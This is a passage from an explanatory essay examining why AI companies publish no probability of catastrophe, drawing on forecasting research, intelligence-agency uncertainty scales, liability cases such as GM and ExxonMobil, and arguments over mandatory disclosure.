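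Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Forecasters who assign zero probability to something that then happens also get an infinitely bad logarithmic score, so those who are unsure have a reason to lean upwards. Narayanan and Kapoor say there are also reasons the estimates might be too low, but they leave those out because they place the burden of proof on people who want governments to restrict AI. That may be a good principle for a government, but it is no reason to think the true risk is low.

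Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't impose costly restrictions because of such numbers, since a government has to justify its restrictions to people who could reasonably reject the numbers. They think the figures fail even as signals of a person's outlook. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that an optimist's figure ought to be about a thousand times smaller.

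### The replies

Hickman (2024) defended probabilities for rare events in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She disclosed that she works for the forecasting site Metaculus. According to a summary of her post on the Effective Altruism Forum, she argued that numbers complement scenarios and verbal forecasts, and that they let people see who keeps making accurate predictions about AI progress. Her argument is persuasive about AI progress, which people can check every few months. But Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of that kind are useful, so her argument doesn't settle the dispute about extinction.

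In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), the podcast Doom Debates dismissed the essay as misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, the method of updating degrees of belief as evidence arrives. That seems unfair, because the essay accepts such degrees of belief as legitimate and asks whether anyone should act on them.

The best reply came from a reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk", which is itself a judgment about existential risk. If nobody can estimate the danger well enough to justify slowing down, it is hard to see how anyone can know that slowing down makes it worse.

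Another reader raised a difficulty that is more serious for companies. People can estimate the danger from asteroids as if nobody tried to stop them, then estimate how much a defence would help. AI has no such baseline, because the danger exists only if people build AI, and companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions. A company that published a probability would have to say how much of its own future safety work it was counting on. Amodei's image of a fork in the future is one way to do this.

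Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to public policy, and write that forecasts "may be helpful to companies and other private decision makers". A company doesn't need the consent of every reasonable citizen before it delays a product, so their strongest premise doesn't apply to it. They also want anyone who publishes a forecast to explain the process and evidence behind it, which a company could do at least as well as someone interviewed at a conference.

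### How the forecasts have turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, all of them short-term. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, reviewed them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* and found that both the superforecasters and the subject experts had underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

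The superforecasters did worse on the AI questions, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who takes the extinction figures seriously should prefer the superforecasters' lower ones. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts' higher figures for extinction could still be wrong, since a person can be wrong about how fast AI improves and right about how dangerous it is. The organisers found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their views of the long-term risks. That supports the essay's claim that a forecaster's record is little guide to who is right on extinction.

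The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. So a pooled estimate from a company's leaders would probably be more accurate than one leader's answer on a stage, at least for questions that resolve within a few years. Pooling can't remove an error that everyone shares, such as the general underestimate of AI progress.

The wording of a question can also affect the answer more than the forecaster's expertise does. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models drafted and people checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two medians from the same survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116.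 Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk.

### Institutions that publish their judgments anyway

Intelligence agencies faced this problem before AI companies did. In 1951 a board of American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The board had agreed on a phrase but not on a probability, much as a company might agree that a risk is "big enough to take seriously". Kent thought analysts had a duty to decide how likely the attack was and then find words that conveyed exactly that.

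According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used unexplained language about confidence, and Congress responded in 2004 by requiring a check on whether agencies express uncertainty properly. The rules are now in *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains a similar scale, as does the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) for climate scientists.

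| American intelligence | British intelligence | Climate panel (IPCC) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40–50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
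| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95–100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The British guidance explains that analysts use words because a figure like 55% would suggest a precision they don't have. Hassabis refuses to give a p(doom) for the same reason. But the words stand for ranges, so readers know roughly what they mean. The guidance also warns against sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which seem to make a judgment without stating it. Anthropic's warning that AI "could pose" existential risks if people develop it irresponsibly has this form.

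An AI company couldn't use one of these scales unchanged. An American analyst who agreed with Amodei's range of 10% to 25% would have to call a civilizational catastrophe "very unlikely" or "unlikely". At the bottom of the British scale, "remote chance" covers both one in thirty and one in a million, a difference that matters a lot when the harm is extinction. A company would need several grades below 1%, and it should always print the percentages beside the words, because Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers interpret such words differently depending on how bad the outcome is.

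The agencies also separate how likely something is from how good the evidence is. An analyst can judge an event likely with low confidence, but the American rules don't allow both in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. An AI company could similarly give an estimate of 5% and say that it has low confidence in it. Thin evidence would then be a reason to report low confidence, and the American standards say analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong".

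The climate panel's rules allow scientists to stop short of a probability. Depending on the evidence, they can report only whether something will rise or fall, its order of magnitude, a range, or a full probability distribution. If the processes are too poorly understood for any of these, they describe the evidence and how far they agree about it. A company could honestly say that it can estimate only the order of magnitude of the risk, that is, whether it is nearer 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. Olah gave Anthropic's scenarios roughly equal odds because of the lack of evidence, so by that standard it would have been better to say that nobody knows.

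An institution can also publish a judgment when its members disagree. In 2021 the American intelligence agencies disagreed about where COVID-19 came from, and ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* reported the disagreement. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought natural exposure to an infected animal most likely, with low confidence. One agency thought a laboratory incident most likely, with moderate confidence, and analysts at three others couldn't agree on either explanation. Readers learned more from this than they would have from an average. In January 2025 the CIA said that a laboratory origin was more likely, with low confidence. Fortune (2025) reported that the finding was not based on new intelligence, so an institution can publish a judgment that depends on how its analysts weigh old evidence.

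### What a company could publish

Suppose the company with the five invented leaders wanted to follow these examples. It would define the catastrophe and the time span, then ask each leader to write down an estimate before any discussion, as Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. That matters especially in a company whose chief executive has already announced his own figure. It could then publish a statement like this:

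> Our five leaders put the chance at 50%, 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.1%. They have low confidence in these estimates, mainly because nobody has yet tested safety methods on systems more capable than people.

The company wouldn't have to choose between the mean and the median, and List and Pettit's theorem wouldn't be an obstacle, because the statement claims no collective view. A survey of the whole staff could work the same way, with anonymous answers grouped by department. Such a survey would be a more careful version of Olah's remark about his colleagues' views.

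Such a survey would not sample informed people fairly, since some who think the risk is 50% won't work at the company and some who think it is zero would rather work elsewhere. The staff also have money at stake. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The climate panel and the intelligence agencies don't sell what they warn about. Outsiders would be wise to treat a company's figure as evidence of what its people believe and look elsewhere for the best estimate of the danger.

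### How much of the silence this explains

These difficulties are a good explanation for the absence of a precise figure. Any single number would depend on a choice of method that readers couldn't see, and an official number might persuade people that the company had calculated it. Chief executives can guess in an interview without giving that impression. Google DeepMind's position is also fairly consistent, because its longtime leader declined to give a number for the same reason its researchers might.

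They explain much less about Anthropic. Amodei repeated a range of 10% to 25% over almost three years, and Evan Hubinger published a figure of more than 10% for a specific decade. If the evidence was good enough for them to give the public these figures, it was good enough for the company to report that its leaders' estimates fall in such a range and deserve little confidence. Otherwise, the company might have discouraged its chief executive from repeating the range in June 2026.

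All three companies could also overcome some of the difficulties with little effort. Defining "very low" in percentages would take a page, and collecting written estimates from a leadership team would take an afternoon. Anthropic already publishes a range for how much AI has sped up its own research. Measuring that speed-up is easier than estimating the chance of extinction, but the range shows that the company is willing to publish an uncertain number that outsiders can dispute.

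## Legal, commercial and political reasons for publishing no figure

A company might prefer not to publish a probability of catastrophe even if it trusted its estimate. None of the three companies seems to have said why it publishes no figure, so any account of their motives is inference.

Some of the companies' leaders have explained their own reluctance to give a figure. Hassabis thinks a number would imply false precision. Amodei, who now prefers to describe the future as diverging paths, told CNN that he had used flat percentages because they were easy to express, according to The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*. But diverging paths are a reason to publish more numbers, one for each path, and he gave none.

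Jacob Coxon seems to be the only former employee who has offered a motive: executives want to sound sensible. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he resigned two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, so he gave up money to speak. But he was describing how executives talk to the press, and a company's documents could be bland for other reasons. In *We asked Claude if Anthropic’s AI could be a ‘catastrophic risk’*, Gulf News asked Anthropic's chatbot about the warning in the prospectus, and it called the warning "a disclosure, not a forecast". The newspaper sensibly added that a chatbot's answer isn't a statement from management.

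### Proof of what the company knew

People who sue an AI developer over an accident usually try to show that the developer was careless. American judges sometimes apply a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. Like the calculation behind OpenAI's operating assumption, it multiplies the probability of an accident by the loss it would cause and compares the result with the cost of a precaution. A defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the expected loss. Suppose a company publishes a 1% chance that its new model will cause a $10 billion cyberattack, then skips a $20 million safeguard that would have prevented one. The expected loss is $100 million, so the company looks careless, and it has itself supplied the probability, the hardest number to establish. In California, a jury can add punitive damages if the defendant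 acted with "conscious disregard" for other people's safety, and a published figure would help to prove that the company was conscious of the risk.

California's attorney general has already used OpenAI's warnings against it in this way, although they contained no numbers. Withholding an official figure also protects a company only partly, because in federal courts a plaintiff can generally use what employees said about their own work while they worked there. Amodei's 25% might therefore reach a jury even though Anthropic never published it. An official figure would still be worse for the defence, because the plaintiff's lawyers could demand the drafts and dissenting estimates that went into it.

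If companies publish no figure because they fear lawsuits, they should worry most about probabilities for disasters that leave survivors, since no one could sue after extinction. They should also be willing to publish if lawmakers kept the figures out of court. Congress has set a similar rule for air accidents, barring plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages.

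### What happened in other industries

In 1973 Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors, worked out what deaths in fuel-fed fires cost the company. He assumed 500 deaths a year, valued each at $200,000, and divided by the 41 million GM cars on the road:

500 × $200,000 / 41,000,000 ≈ $2.40 per car

A Los Angeles jury saw his memo in 1999, in a case about six people who were badly burned when another car hit their Chevrolet Malibu from behind and it caught fire. According to reports of the trial, the jurors also learned that GM had priced a safer fuel system at $8.59 per car. Under Hand's formula, GM could argue that it had behaved reasonably, since $8.59 is more than $2.40. The jury awarded $4.9 billion, which the judge later cut to about $1.2 billion. The economist Kip Viscusi tested similar cases on mock jurors and found that companies that had weighed the costs and risks beforehand tended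 to face larger punitive awards. This history gives lawyers a good reason to advise clients against putting such calculations in writing.

A company can be sued over a number it publishes, as ExxonMobil was. It had told investors what future cost of carbon emissions it assumed in its planning. New York's attorney general sued in 2018, arguing that the company often used lower figures internally. ExxonMobil won in 2019, but only after a full trial, because the state hadn't proved that the published figures would have misled a reasonable investor. An AI company whose senior people give estimates from almost zero to 25% could face the same accusation whichever number it published.

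The tobacco companies got into trouble by hiding what they knew. In 1963 a lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 the heads of the seven largest American tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they didn't believe it was. Four years later, after many such documents had become public, the biggest companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years.

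These cases apply only partly to AI companies. The tobacco companies reassured the public about a danger they had recognised in private, whereas Amodei has been more alarming on stage than Anthropic is in its filings. By publishing an honest figure, an AI company would weaken any claim that it had hidden the danger, which was the worst part of the case against the tobacco companies. It would still have GM's problem of having known about a danger and gone ahead. But Ivey started from deaths that happened every year, while a figure for AI catastrophe would be a judgment about something that has never happened. The company could tell a jury that its figure was a guess, though that would be awkward to say about an official document.

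### Customers, investors and staff

An office manager choosing a chatbot might avoid one whose maker sees a 10% chance of mass death, even if the estimate covers every company's AI and a competitor that gives no figure adds to the same risk. The first company to publish a figure would therefore bear the commercial harm alone. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, reacted similarly to Evan Hubinger's post. She suspected that some of the talk was marketing, but told the BBC she would urge investors not to put money into the company, according to Vesti.bg's *Шансът ИИ да убие хората е над 10%*.

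Investors still bought the shares, and trading opened about a third above the offering price ten weeks after Hubinger's post. Buyers may have treated his figure as one employee's opinion, so an official one could have done more damage. But the number was already public, and it is hard to believe that putting it in a company document would have driven most of them away.

An official figure would be even less likely to shock staff. CBS News reported that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support international work on pacing automated AI development. A figure might still push some of them to leave if it was much higher than the company's behaviour implied.

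Companies may also have a commercial incentive to exaggerate the risk. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as "fear marketing" before the share sale. But no company has published a probability figure, which suggests that frightening numbers don't help sell AI.

### Politicians on both sides

Politicians on both sides of the regulation debate could use a published probability. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, could cite a company's official estimate of 15% as an admission of the danger. Opponents of regulation could call the company alarmist. Constantin reported that a senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop". President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson defended continued development so that China wouldn't take the lead, according to El Destape's *El director de Anthropic denunció que se ocultaron los riesgos*.

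Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for regulation, which counts against this explanation, because a company that wants laws should welcome a number that makes them seem urgent. But a company may want only some laws. Amodei said that an AI "kill switch" could be a good idea but that "completely banning it" was the wrong approach, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. An official figure of 25% would support a ban at least as strongly as it would support the audits he favours, because audits seem a mild response to a one in four chance of disaster.

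If a company withheld its estimate only to avoid a public political fight, it should be willing to share the figure privately with officials it trusts. In Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026), Amodei says he talks every day to people in the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the intelligence agencies. Nobody outside those conversations seems to know whether he gives them a probability of catastrophe.

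### A figure that calls for a limit

If a company published a risk estimate of 5%, people would ask at what percentage it would stop. Stuart Russell's limit is a yearly risk of one in a hundred million. Hubinger's figure, averaged over the decade it covers, is about a million times higher. The company would have to defend a much looser limit than Russell's or explain why it had none. If its estimate later rose from 5% to 8%, people would expect it to act.

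Anthropic's documents show that critics can check a numerical threshold more easily than a verbal rating. The company had published a doubling in the speed of AI progress as its threshold, so critics could see how close Mythos 5.2 came to it. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", nobody could identify a threshold it had crossed.

The doubling threshold is also evidence against this explanation, because Anthropic chose to publish it. But crossing it doesn't force the company to stop, since its remaining promises to delay cover only a few situations. A limit on the probability of catastrophe would be harder for the company to accept. According to The Straits Times, the September draft of Anthropic's prospectus stressed that the company had to keep releasing new models to stay competitive. A business wouldn't want to tell investors that and also name the probability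 at which it would have to stop.

The four explanations predict different behaviour if circumstances change:

| What the company mainly fears | It would probably give a figure if |
|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Plaintiffs couldn't use the figure in court |
| Losing customers and investors | Every competitor had to publish one too |
| Political attack | It could give the figure to officials in confidence |
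| Having to act on the figure | Nobody would expect a limit to go with it |

The European code of practice could help show why companies publish no probability figures, because they send their risk estimates to the AI Office and publish at most a summary. If they give the office numerical probabilities, fear of how customers or politicians might react would seem a better explanation for not publishing them. If they use only words there too, they are probably avoiding giving a number even in private, either because they don't trust it or because the code also requires them to say how much risk they accept.

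### Testing the explanations on the record

Most of these explanations fit poorly with executives volunteering figures. Customers and politicians notice what Amodei says on stage far more than what Anthropic writes in an appendix. If Anthropic feared their reaction, it should have stopped him from giving figures, but for almost three years it didn't. Fear of having to act on a figure fits better, because his estimates don't commit anyone to act. He turned against such figures in September 2026, when Anthropic's lawyers were preparing the share sale, so legal advice could explain the change as well as the reason he gave.

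OpenAI has changed how it describes catastrophic risk several times but has never published a probability. In 2023 it said it would operate as if the risks were existential, and its April 2026 principles left out the word "existential". The reason may be commercial, since OpenAI had removed the cap on its investors' profits six months earlier. But it made its strongest statement, that it would rather never build superintelligence than have people lose control of the future, on 30 November 2026, two weeks after California sued it. That timing is hard to explain by worry about liability. By then OpenAI had also postponed its share sale, so it had fewer investors to reassure.

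Commercial and political fears can't explain why OpenAI also published no probability of catastrophe in 2018, when it was a nonprofit with no products or shareholders and few politicians had heard of it. OpenAI did attach a promise to a rough probability in the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, when it gave up nothing by making the promise. It doesn't seem to have done so since, as we would expect if companies avoid numbers that could bind them.

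Fear of having to act fits the record best of the four explanations, followed by legal caution. Neither is proven, and both could be true alongside the simpler explanation that nobody at these companies trusts any particular number.

Anthropic has the most to gain from a reputation for candour. Amodei told CBS News that "for too long the industry lied to people" about the risks, and he excluded Anthropic from the charge. Publishing no figure is therefore more awkward for Anthropic than for Google, and critics have begun to treat its warnings as a sales technique. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter about the share sale, accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Its signatories include Nate Soares, whose institute wants to stop the race to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to go faster. They would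 presumably give very different probabilities of catastrophe, so Anthropic could expect an attack from one side or the other whatever figure it chose.

### Whether companies should have to publish

The main argument for a legal duty to publish a figure is that everyone bears the risk, so everyone is entitled to know what the people creating it believe. A duty would also remove the penalty for publishing first, because customers comparing chatbots would see a number from every company, and it would let outsiders see the numbers change. European medicine leaflets are a partial precedent. In them, a "very common" side effect is one that affects more than 1 in 10 people, and a "very rare" one affects fewer than 1 in 10,000, so manufacturers can't choose their own meanings for these words.

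A single number would still leave out why the company is building AI. Anthropic's Amodei points to medical cures and to the authoritarian countries that would build the technology anyway. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that many of its staff thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because there would be less spare computing power for a sudden jump. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how much safer it thinks its own participation makes the world. A more useful disclosure would estimate the risk both with and without the company, such as "we put the risk at 15% with us in the race and 17% without us". The company's whole defence would then rest on the two-point difference, which people could dispute.

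The case against a duty begins with the weakness of the estimates, since there is "no scientific way" to determine the odds, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) put it. Companies could also shrink a required figure without lying. Suppose a company believes there is a 10% chance that somebody's AI causes a catastrophe within ten years. It could report:

- the risk for the next year only, about 1%
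- its own share of that, if it is one of five equal developers, about 0.2%
- only the part due to misalignment, if that is half, about 0.1%

The last figure is a hundredth of the first belief, and every step is defensible.

An official estimate can also be biased towards the figure that suits the institution. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He suspected that the managers wanted to reassure the government, which paid for the flights. Over the whole programme, two shuttles were lost in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

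At Anthropic the bias may be in the opposite direction for now, if Samuel Marks is right that senior staff are the most concerned. But if the company had to publish a figure every year, its lawyers and sales department would review it first. Legislators could reduce the problem by specifying the event, the time span and the developers covered, and by requiring a range of anonymous staff estimates instead of one official number. They could also bar plaintiffs from using the estimates in court, as Congress did with accident reports. That would make it easier for staff to be honest, but it would take useful evidence away from people harmed by the technology.
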